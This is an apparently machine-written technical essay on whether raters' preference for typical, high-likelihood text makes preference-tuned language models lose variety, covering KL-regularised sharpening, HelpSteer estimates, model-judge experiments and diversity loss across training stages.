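In this model of training, the raters' bias rewards log-likelihood, and these researchers define sharpening as rewarding log-likelihood. "The raters' bias passed into the model" and "tuning sharpened the base model" can therefore describe the same step.

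The equivalence also means that we cannot tell from a tuned model's output where its sharpening came from. Suppose a tuned model tells the four jokes with probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Raters whose α equals β could have produced these probabilities from the original base model. If the reference model already had these probabilities, raters with no typicality preference could have left them unchanged. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look at the ratings or the reference model.

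Likely answers may also be better answers. The formula has separate terms for quality and typicality, but training uses only their sum. If true quality rises by c for each unit of log-likelihood, the exponent becomes 1 + (α + c)/β, so equal increases in α and c have the same effect on the tuned model. Huang and colleagues rely on c being positive, as it often seems to be in mathematics. Among equally funny jokes, c is zero by definition, so any sharpening would have to come from α or from something outside the formula.

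### Average or total log-likelihood?

The values of α so far were invented for the example. In their October 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues estimate α from people's ratings of equally correct answers, and get 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the formula gives a γ of 6.7, which would be severe sharpening. In the four-joke example, the model would tell joke A about 87% of the time.

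However, the estimate is not in the units that the formula needs. It measures the effect of the average log-likelihood per token, whereas π_ref in the formula is the probability of a whole answer, so its logarithm is the total over all tokens. An α of 0.57 means that an answer gains 0.57 units of reward if its log-likelihood is higher by one nat per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

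For long answers, it matters a great deal whether reward rises by 0.57 per nat of total log-likelihood or per nat of average log-likelihood per token. Suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, and one is more predictable by 0.6 nats per token. (This is about one standard deviation of the gap between paired answers in the data, judging from the odds ratios that Zhang and colleagues report.) Their total log-likelihoods differ by 120 nats. If reward depended on the total, the rewards would differ by 68, and raters would almost never choose the less typical answer. On the per-token reading, the rewards differ by 0.34, and raters choose the more typical answer about 58% of the time. Only the per-token reading fits the modest preference for typical text in the ratings.

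To convert the estimate, divide it by the answer's number of tokens, T. The reward per nat of total log-likelihood is then α/T, and for answers that all have T tokens

γ = 1 + α/(βT)

Zhang and colleagues do not make this conversion in their derivation and conclude only that α is positive, so the following figures are a new calculation from their estimate. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, γ is about 1.29 for a joke of 20 tokens and about 1.03 for an answer of 200 tokens. It is 6.7 only for an answer of a single token.

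An exponent of 1.03 would raise joke A's probability only from 0.40 to about 0.404, because the four jokes' total log-probabilities differ by at most 1.4 nats. The two long answers differ by 120 nats, so the same exponent shifts their log-odds by 0.57 × 0.6 / 0.1, or about 3.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 31.

This matters for kinds of answer but hardly for those two texts, because the likelier one was already more probable by a factor of e^120, a number with more than 50 digits. Suppose a model gives advice in a conventional style half the time and in an unusual style the other half. Any one conventional answer is far more probable than any one unusual answer, but there are far more ways to be unusual, so the two styles come up equally often. If the conventional answers are all more predictable than the unusual ones by 0.6 nats per token, the typicality preference multiplies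 the odds of the conventional style by 31, and the tuned model would use that style about 97% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β:

| KL coefficient β | Exponent γ for 200-token answers | Odds of the conventional style multiplied by | Share of answers in the conventional style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.003 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.006 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 31 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 1.06 | about 930 | 99.9% |

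With a β of 1, the model uses the conventional style exactly as often as raters prefer a conventional answer to an unusual one. With a smaller β, it uses that style more often than raters prefer it. These shares describe the ideal optimum, and a training run that starts from an even split and stops early may not reach them.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The estimate of 0.57 is on the Bradley–Terry scale. If developers halved all their rewards before training and left β unchanged, the shift would fall from 3.4 nats to 1.7. A reward model might also learn only part of the raters' preference for typical text, or exaggerate it.

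The gap of 0.6 nats per token is also uncertain, because it comes from pairs of answers in a dataset, and one model's answers to the same prompt may differ less. If the two styles differed by only 0.2 nats per token, a β of 0.1 would raise the conventional style from 50% to about 76%. That is a clear loss of variety, but most people would not call it mode collapse.

Real models can favor one option much more strongly than this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the options exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. The paper traces the failure to tuning after pretraining.

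That gap concerns a choice between short options, while the 3.4 nats above concerns styles of a long answer, so the two are not directly comparable. The exponent of 6.7 applies to a one-token answer if we assume that raters of such short answers have the same typicality preference. A base model would then need to favour one option by about 2.1 nats, or eight to one, for the gap to reach 14 nats. If the base model's choice were nearly even, a typicality preference of this size could not produce such a gap, because sharpening only enlarges existing differences.

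### Answers of different lengths

Whether raters reward the total or the average also affects which answers gain when their lengths differ. If raters rewarded the total, as in the original formula, they would push the tuned model towards short answers.

Mittal and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models directly on total log-likelihood. At the end of training, a small Qwen model scored 60.0% on mathematics questions when every answer had to run to a fixed length during training. It scored 19.6% when it could end its answers at any point, although an earlier checkpoint of the same run had reached 63.5%. With another Qwen model, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply while the reward kept improving and the answers kept getting shorter. The training was therefore improving the reward as intended, but the reward was a bad target.

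A preference for high average log-likelihood does not favour short answers in this way, but when lengths differ, its effect is no longer distribution sharpening. Suppose one joke has 5 tokens with a log-likelihood of −2 nats each, for a total of −10, and another has 12 tokens at −1 nat each, for a total of −12. The reference model produces the short joke about seven times as often as the long one. But the long joke's average log-likelihood is 1 nat higher, which adds 5.7 nats to its log-odds against the short joke when α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. If the jokes are equally funny, the tuned model produces the long one about 40 times as often as the short one.

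Sharpening raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, so it can never reverse a ranking like this. The tuned model has still moved towards predictable wording and may have lost variety. The claim that a typicality preference sharpens the model is therefore exact if raters respond to total log-likelihood. If they respond to the average, which is the assumption behind the published estimate, the claim is exact only among answers of equal length.

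### When the reference model is not the base model

Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol, π_ref, for the base model that measures typicality and for the model that the KL penalty protects. In practice, the penalty usually protects the instruction-tuned model. If raters favour what the base model finds likely, the reward contains α log π_base, and the best model becomes

π* ∝ π_ref · π_base^(α/β) · e^(r_true/β)

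Among equally good answers, the tuned model's distribution is a product of two different models' distributions. An answer is likely if both models give it a high probability, and unlikely if either gives it a very low one. Whether variety falls depends on how much the two models agree.

The table shows this calculation for the four jokes, with α equal to β and two possible reference models. The first has already sharpened the base model's probabilities by squaring them. The second ranks the jokes in the opposite order from the base model.

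| Model | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Chance that two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reference model that agrees with it | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| The same model after preference optimization | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Reference model that reverses it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The same model after preference optimization | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

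In the first case, the typicality preference sharpens a model that was already sharper than the base model, giving the base model's probabilities cubed. In the second case, raters with the same preference make the tuned model more varied, because they raise the probability of jokes that instruction tuning had made rare. A positive α therefore guarantees sharpening only when the reference model is the base model or ranks equally good answers much as the base model does.

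Such agreement is plausible for jokes. An instruction-tuned model learned most of its jokes as a base model, and a short period of tuning may not change which ones it assigns the highest probability. Agreement is less plausible for the form of an answer, because instruction-tuned models often reply in a chatbot style that is rarer in the base model's training text.

Instruction tuning also removes some diversity before raters compare any answers. In the poems that Zhang and colleagues measured, more than half of the diversity was lost before preference optimization began, so the formula can apply only to the later loss. If α were zero and the answers were equally good, the ideal tuned model would keep the diversity that remained.

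What raters find typical may also differ from what is likely under the base model. People who read chatbot answers all day may come to find the chatbot style most familiar. Their preference would then follow the log-likelihood of the instruction-tuned model more closely than that of the base model. The product would again become a power, this time of the instruction-tuned model's distribution, and training would sharpen that model's habits, including those it did not get from the base model.

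## Do preference data show a bias toward typical text?

The derivation assumes that raters reward typical text, and Zhang and colleagues used ratings to test this in two ways. They estimated the typicality weight α from ratings of equally correct answers, and they counted how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one in four other datasets. In both tests, more likely answers won more often than not. The theory assumes they would still win if the answers were equally good in every respect, which is much less certain.

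### Ratings of equally correct answers

In the HelpSteer dataset, raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the answer's true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs from the training data, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They then calculated each answer's average log-likelihood per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

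Next, they fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the pairs, using only the difference in average log-likelihood to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The coefficient on that difference, which estimates α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM. Both estimates were about eight or nine times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

When one answer's advantage in average log-likelihood grew by one standard deviation, its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, raters would therefore choose one with a one-standard-deviation advantage about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also mention an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points in the chance of winning, which is the difference between being one standard deviation less likely than the rival answer and being one standard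 deviation more likely.

This kind of regression cannot use pairs with equal helpfulness scores because they have no winner, so the estimate presumably describes only the pairs in which raters saw a difference. If raters often gave equally correct answers the same helpfulness score, typicality would determine the winner in fewer comparisons than the odds imply.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on 28,283 pairs, including pairs with unequal correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

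| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Implied standard deviation (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equally correct | 0.57 | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equally correct | 0.65 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 | 1.24 |

The larger set has a slightly smaller α but a larger odds ratio because the gaps within its pairs are about twice as wide. The coefficient α gives the effect of a gap of one nat per token, whereas the odds ratio gives the effect of a gap of one standard deviation. The odds ratio equals e raised to the power of α times the standard deviation, so we can calculate the standard deviations in the last column from α and the odds ratio.

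The larger odds ratios therefore show that answers with unequal correctness scores also differ more in likelihood, not that raters have a stronger preference for typical text. This is an early hint that likelihood and quality are hard to separate.

Zhang and colleagues included the same regression results in a submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, and they still say in their ICML 2026 abstract that they verified the bias on preference datasets. The ICLR submission cites a different paper for HelpSteer than the October 2025 preprint does, so anyone repeating the analysis would need to check which version of HelpSteer the original analysis used.

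### How often the likelier answer wins

Most other preference datasets have no separate scores for correctness, so for four of them Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure, which they call the typicality bias rate. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher likelihood under a base model. If the choices were unrelated to likelihood, the rate would be about 50%.

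They repeated the count with five base models. The table gives the values from their chart, assuming the bars are in the same order as the legend.

| Dataset | Who judged | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 54.2% | 56.4% | 52.4% | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| HelpSteer 2 | People | 56.2% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
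| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58.0% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 59.0% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 61.7% |

All 20 rates are above 50%. Zhang and colleagues write that the rates consistently exceed chance by 4 to 12 percentage points, but the plotted values exceed it by 1.6 to 11.7 points, and two exceed it by less than 4. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about ±2 points, so the lowest rate, 51.6%, is consistent with no preference.

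Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to human annotators. However, GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback, and the Skywork data mix different kinds of judgment. Only TL;DR and HelpSteer 2 record human choices. Averaged over the five base models, the more likely answer won about 54% of the time in TL;DR and about 59% in HelpSteer 2. People choosing between summaries may have relied more on whether each one matched the original text. Whatever the reason, the difference makes it risky to assume one value of α for every task.

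Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they compared total or average log-likelihood to get these rates. If they compared totals, the shorter answer would usually count as the more typical one. They probably compared averages, because they did so for HelpSteer.

Larger base models tend to give higher rates. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model gave a higher rate in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, and the same rate in the other. Qwen3-4B is an exception, with the highest rates on two datasets despite being one of the smallest models.

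This trend may count against processing fluency as the explanation, though Zhang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. If raters choose likelier answers because they are easier to read, the models that best predict reading times should also best predict raters' choices. Small models predict reading times best, so the rate should fall as models grow. Larger models are better at predicting which words people expect, so perhaps raters respond to familiar content more than to easy reading. Or larger models may give good answers higher probability, in which case the rate rises because it partly measures quality.

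The inference is weak because the differences are small and because even the smallest of these models is about 30 times the size of GPT-2 small, the model used in the reading-time research. Repeating the count with models that small would be more informative.

### Is the preference a bias?

Suppose two correct answers explain how to reset a router. One gives the steps in order, while the other repeats itself, misspells several menu names and stops mid-sentence. Raters will find the first answer more helpful, and a base model will probably give it a higher average log-likelihood. This pair would raise the estimate of α even though the raters made no mistake.

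Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, coherence, length and style. Some of the estimated 0.57 may therefore arise because likelier answers really do tend to be better. If better writing explains most of the estimate, there is much less bias to correct.

The problem is worse for the typicality rates, which do not control for quality at all. Suppose that in 16 of every 100 pairs, one answer is plainly worse and also less likely, and raters always reject it. In the other 84 pairs, they choose at random. The likelier answer then wins 16 + 42 = 58 times, even though raters have no preference for typical text. About 23 such pairs in every 100 would be enough to produce the highest rate in the table, 61.7%.

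*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account in which a sentence's probability depends on how often people express its message and on whether the sentence expresses that message without errors. A sentence with an error can therefore be more probable than a correct one if its message is more common. In one example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

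To study grammar, Hu and colleagues compare sentences with nearly the same message, so that an error is the main difference between them. A test for a typicality preference instead needs answers that are equally well written but differ in how common their content and phrasing are. Two answers from a preference dataset usually differ in both writing quality and typicality.

In Hu and colleagues' model, each error multiplies a sentence's probability by a small factor. If that factor is one in 100,000, each error lowers the log-probability by about 11.5 nats. One error in a 200-token answer would then lower its average log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats per token, and ten would lower it by almost 0.6, about one standard deviation of the gap between HelpSteer's equally correct answers. An occasional typo therefore could not explain much of the variation in likelihood, but a minority of careless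 answers could explain part of the link between likelihood and ratings.

Length could also contribute. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict because there is little context, and they make up more of a short text's average. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, met this problem when measuring how predictable stories were. One model had answered a prompt with the single word "Silence", which had an average surprisal of 6.2 nats per token when they scored it without the prompt. They fixed this by placing the prompt before each story.

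Zhang and colleagues' formula also takes the prompt into account, but the start of an answer may still be harder to predict than the rest. If the first ten tokens have a surprisal of 4 nats each and later ones have 1.5, a 20-token answer averages 2.75 nats per token and a 200-token answer about 1.6. Raters who liked long answers would therefore appear to like typical ones, and the HelpSteer regressions can't distinguish the two preferences because they have no term for length.

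Style is even harder to separate from quality. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's preferences between chatbot answers. The paper warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting, and that the effect of style is difficult to distinguish from a genuine preference. Speed may also matter, because users may perceive a faster response as more fluent, although speed has nothing to do with the wording.

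It is hard to tell whether preference data show a bias, partly because it is unclear what should count as quality. If a conventional layout helps people find what they need, they have a good reason to prefer it. Calling that preference a bias requires saying what the better answer would have been, which is easy when an answer gets a date wrong but much harder when the answer is a joke.

The estimate could also be too low. People are more inclined to believe claims that are easy to process, so HelpSteer's raters may have given typical answers higher scores for correctness as well as for helpfulness. Suppose an unusual answer and a typical one have the same correctness score, but the typical one earned part of its score by sounding familiar. The unusual answer is then more accurate. If raters find the two equally helpful, the regression would show no preference for typical text, even though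 familiarity had made up for the typical answer's lower accuracy.

### Likelihood and rated quality

The formula assumes that raters reward extra log-likelihood at the same rate, however predictable the text already is. In 2020, however, Hugh Zhang and three co-authors, whose work Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, found that the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. Very unlikely text tends to be incoherent, and very likely text can become repetitive.

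Their finding is from before chat assistants were common, but it shows how fitting a straight line could mislead. If most answers in a dataset lie on the rising part of the curve, a regression will find a positive α. Raters may not continue to reward predictability after training has pushed a model beyond that range.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 300 human ratings of text quality on a five-point scale. The correlation between the ratings and the estimated probability that a machine had written the text was 0.097, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

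Raters may still care about predictability despite this result, because Garcés Arias and colleagues correlated the ratings with a classifier's estimate of machine authorship, not with log-likelihood itself. The classifier combined average log-likelihood with a measure of how varied the wording was, and it could give a high probability of machine authorship to text that was too predictable or too erratic. It gave a probability of 1.00 to model output that repeated the same sentence about commanding a battalion, changing only the battalion's number and the year, and 0.88 to output that broke down into misspelled fragments. A score that is high at both extremes could show almost no correlation with quality even if raters clearly preferred more predictable text over most of the range in between.

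The average ratings for each method of generating text are more informative. Beam search, which keeps the continuations with the highest overall probability, had the lowest average (2.00), and text by human writers had the highest (3.26). People often choose words to which a model assigns fairly low probability. When Garcés Arias and colleagues kept only a model's ten most probable tokens at each step, they excluded about 18% of the tokens that human writers had used.

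The text raters liked best was therefore not the text to which a model would assign the highest probability. This is evidence against the rule that more probable text always gets higher ratings. It is weaker evidence on whether raters prefer the more typical of two good answers, because beam search often produced repetitive text, which raters have an obvious reason to dislike.

### Do model judges favour predictable stories?

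Developers often use language models as raters. UltraFeedback, for example, uses ratings from GPT-4. If model raters prefer typical text, tuning on their ratings could sharpen models even if people have no such preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which model judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than people did. If GPT-4 does the same, its ratings may overstate how much people like typical text.

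Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether the training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. OLMo-2 has a base model, an instruction-tuned model, a DPO model and a final model trained further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr has only the first three stages, so its DPO model is the final version.

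Each of the seven models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one asking for a very short story about the last phone call ever made. After removing 11 empty answers, Nik Khah and Bahreini had 1,389 stories. They measured each story's predictability by its average surprisal per token under the other family's base model, so that no model scored its own writing.

By this measure, both families wrote more predictably after tuning. The average for Zephyr's stories fell 24.9%, from 2.105 nats per token for the base model to 1.581 after instruction tuning. After DPO, it was 24.0% below the base model. For OLMo-2, the three tuned models were 9.2%, 7.0% and 7.7% below the base model. Essentially the whole drop came from instruction tuning, which took place before the models learned from any comparison between answers.

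Nik Khah and Bahreini also scored each family's stories with that family's own models, subtracting a story's surprisal under the base model from its surprisal under the fully tuned model. This difference was lower for the instruction-tuned model's stories than for the base model's, and lower still for the DPO model's, on all ten prompts in both families. DPO thus continued to move the writing towards the family's tuned style, even though it did not make the stories more predictable under the other family's base model. Part of that style is common to chatbots in general, because the same stories had similar scores under the other family's tuned model.

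To test the models as judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed them two stories by the other family and asked which was better. They read the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token rather than asking for a written verdict, which a base model might be unable to give. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any preference for one position.

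Each judge first had to distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed, but all five tuned models failed. The instruction-tuned version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The judgments about which story was better are therefore more trustworthy than those about creativity.

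Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories. The table shows how much the probability of choosing a story changed for each additional nat of surprisal per token, with length held fixed. A negative number means the judge favoured the more predictable story.

| Judge's family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
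| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | Same as DPO |

OLMo-2's judges slightly preferred predictable stories, but the base model already had this preference, which hardly changed. Zephyr's judges, if they had any preference, favoured less predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini could distinguish the preference from zero only for OLMo-2's base model.

With only ten prompts, a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore calculated one-sided 95% upper bounds on the shift towards predictable stories, the largest of which was 0.069 per nat. At that bound, tuning could have raised the chance of choosing the more predictable story by at most 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for the most unequal pairs.

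With HelpSteer's estimated α of 0.57, the chance of choosing the likelier of two nearly tied answers rises by about 0.14 per nat. This is about twice the largest bound, so tuning probably did not give these judges a new preference as strong as HelpSteer's. But the bounds apply only to the change during tuning. The plausible range for the final OLMo-2 judge's total preference is −0.18 to +0.03, which includes a preference as strong as HelpSteer's.

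The design also makes it hard to distinguish a dislike of predictable stories from a dislike of stories by tuned models, because every pair combined stories from two stages of training and models from the later stages wrote more predictably. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for the stage, some of the slopes changed sign. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the expected shift, and make no claim about whether the judges like or dislike predictable writing.

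Tuning had clearer effects on how the judges responded to story length and order. When asked which story was better, the final Zephyr model preferred longer stories more strongly than its base model did, while the final OLMo-2 model preferred shorter ones more strongly than its base did. Judges also became more sensitive to the order of the stories when asked about creativity.

These results do not rule out that raters' preference for typical text carries over into a model's writing. Preference optimization trains a model to produce answers that raters favour, not to judge stories as raters would. A model might therefore write more conventionally because of its raters without tending to pick the more conventional story when asked to compare two.

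### Can we vary predictability without changing quality?

A cleaner experiment would compare stories from one model at one stage of training that match in length and quality but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create such pairs with the final Zephyr model and twelve prompts. They planned to show the pairs to the judges only if the less predictable stories were still good. To check this, they would score a sample for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which stories were less predictable. Every less predictable story had to score at least 3, and the median score for those stories had to be at least 4.

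Nik Khah and Bahreini first asked the model for a story to which it would give a probability below 10%, a prompt similar to one that Zhang and colleagues recommend for increasing variety. The stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones, and only 11 of 29 pairs differed in the intended direction. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the model wrote melodrama, with apocalypses and hidden rooms, which a base model may assign high probability to in a story.

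Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, by an average of 0.77 nats per token. But in the four pairs that the authors read, the less predictable stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while every ordinary story scored 5. The story that scored 2 has a river on a map, followed by a statement that the river has not existed for centuries and a question about why it is missing from the map.

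Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, by only about 0.18 nats per token on average. They read four of the pairs with the largest differences, in which the less predictable stories scored 4.5, 1, 2 and 4. The stories that scored 1 and 2 both had breaks in logic, such as an inherited debt that turns into a thriving business. They judged the story that scored 4.5 to be better and more creative than its more predictable partner.

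The authors preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs from the last two methods. This resembles the typicality preference that Zhang and colleagues describe, but the authors had good reasons for at least some of their choices. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below, and all three had breaks in logic. Only one of the more predictable stories scored that low, and it read fluently but seemed to miss its prompt. No model judged these pairs, because no method had produced less predictable stories that met the standard.

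Predictability was also less directly linked to quality than Hu and colleagues' account of grammatical errors might suggest. Nik Khah and Bahreini marked seven sentences that broke the logic of three stories, then measured the surprisal of every sentence. Only one of the seven was in the most surprising quarter of its story. Openings and odd premises, such as a bill for cosmic surgeries, were often more surprising than the contradictions. Three stories are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that discarding text with improbable sentences is not enough to remove the effect of quality.

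Nik Khah and Bahreini propose repeating the experiment with a stronger model or with stories written by people, using human ratings to match the stories for quality. Their Zephyr model has only 7 billion parameters, and a current large model could probably write unusual stories that still make sense. To learn about human raters, researchers would also have to ask people, not models, to choose between the matched stories. They would need a measure of quality that does not itself reward familiarity, because if biased raters give an unusual story the same score as a typical one, the unusual story may be better.

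## Would tuned models sharpen if raters had no such bias?

If raters judged answers purely on quality, the typicality weight α would be zero, and ideal preference optimization would leave equally good answers in their original proportions. Tuned models would probably still lose variety. Instruction tuning removes some of it before raters compare anything, real training can end far from the ideal solution, and a reward model may favour common words without having learned this from raters. Some of these causes strengthen what the base model already favoured, as sharpening does, while others push the model towards answers the base model had no particular tendency to give.

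### Instruction tuning

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each training stage in three lines of Olmo 3 models that began from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through instruction tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero line went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and scored how much the answers differed in meaning.

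The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero's 93% is an average over the tasks, and its median is 94%. Almost all of the Think line's loss came at instruction tuning. Karouzos and colleagues describe the Instruct line as collapsing at DPO, although the table shows a larger loss at instruction tuning. Both are correct because the Instruct line began its instruction tuning from the Think line's instruction-tuned model, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. The second round of instruction tuning brought some of the diversity back, and DPO then caused the line's steepest fall.

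The same method therefore reduced diversity in one case and raised it in another, and the main difference was the data. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line was trained on 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three GPT models. A model that imitates two similar teachers learns their narrow range of answers, whether or not those answers were likely under the base model, so the resulting loss of diversity need not be sharpening.

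The wording of the answers also fits imitation better than sharpening. On story prompts, the final Think model's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so it was telling similar stories in different words. A sharpened base model would more likely have repeated its wording too. The comparison is imperfect because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, and a base model may repeat phrases at a temperature that low.

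Instruction tuning can also amplify outputs that were already likely under the base model. Fortier and colleagues' model often compared time to a river, although its tuning data never did. It was tuned on only about a thousand examples, which may have been too few to replace the base model's most likely outputs, as millions of examples can.

The loss at this stage may still involve rater bias. If raters' preferences shaped the teacher models, a model that imitates the teachers could pick up those preferences.

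Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on school mathematics, and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. Stories have no correct answer, but a GPT model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the number of effectively different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, so tuning helps readers who want one good story and leaves less choice for those who want several.

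### When fine-tuning restores diversity

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised training has no built-in tendency to reduce diversity. They measure how often two answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's rate by the rate for the people it is supposed to imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

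Their analysis divides the error of an imperfectly trained model into parts, one of which, random error, always adds repetition. Suppose people tell two jokes equally often, so two people will tell the same joke 50% of the time. If one training run produces a model that tells the jokes 60–40 and another produces a model that tells them 40–60, the models are right on average, but each repeats itself 52% of the time.

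Systematic error can make a model more or less varied than people, because a model that has not finished learning still partly reflects its starting point. If people told the two jokes 80–20 and training had moved the model from 50–50 to 65–35, the model would be more varied than the people.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small models, using people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models were much too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth was close to 1, but a little training made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and training moved all four closer to the human level.

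These results are good evidence that instruction tuning doesn't have to cause collapse. But a survey records many people's answers to the same question, while an instruction dataset often has only one answer for each prompt. A model trained on a single joke for each request for a joke learns little about how many other jokes would have been acceptable.

### An uneven reference model

The ideal solution to preference optimization multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so it carries over any imbalance in the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly.

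They use the example of a user who asks for a drink suggestion. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, but the reference model suggests tea only 10% of the time. With β equal to 1, the odds multiply, and the tuned model suggests tea with probability

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.14

Most raters wanted tea, but the tuned model still suggests coffee 86% of the time. If the reference model almost never suggested tea, the tuned model would almost never suggest it either, no matter how many raters liked tea. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

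In this example the tuned model is slightly more balanced than the reference model, which suggested coffee 90% of the time. "Collapse" here means that the tuned model fails to match the raters, not that tuning made it less varied. If raters are evenly split, preference optimization passes on the reference model's imbalance without increasing it, so the model does not sharpen.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in Llama-2-7B and a smaller model. They generated two answers to each prompt and found that the reference model often assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But this is weak evidence that the models lacked variety. Long answers have such small probabilities that the probabilities of any two are likely to differ by an enormous factor, particularly if their lengths differ, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

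They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety directly. The pure form of this term made the smaller model's text incoherent. A modified version, which still relied on the reference model to recognise natural text, brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. Developers therefore cannot simply remove the reference model, even though it is a source of imbalance.

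### Small differences in reward

Even without a typicality preference, equally good answers seldom receive exactly equal rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. The paper notes that when the KL penalty is as weak as β = 0.001, the ideal solution may consist of effectively one answer.

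If 51% of raters prefer one joke and 49% another, the difference in reward is only 0.04. If the reference model tells both equally often, ideal training with a β of 0.1 produces a model that tells the preferred joke 60% of the time. With a β of 0.01, it tells that joke 98% of the time.

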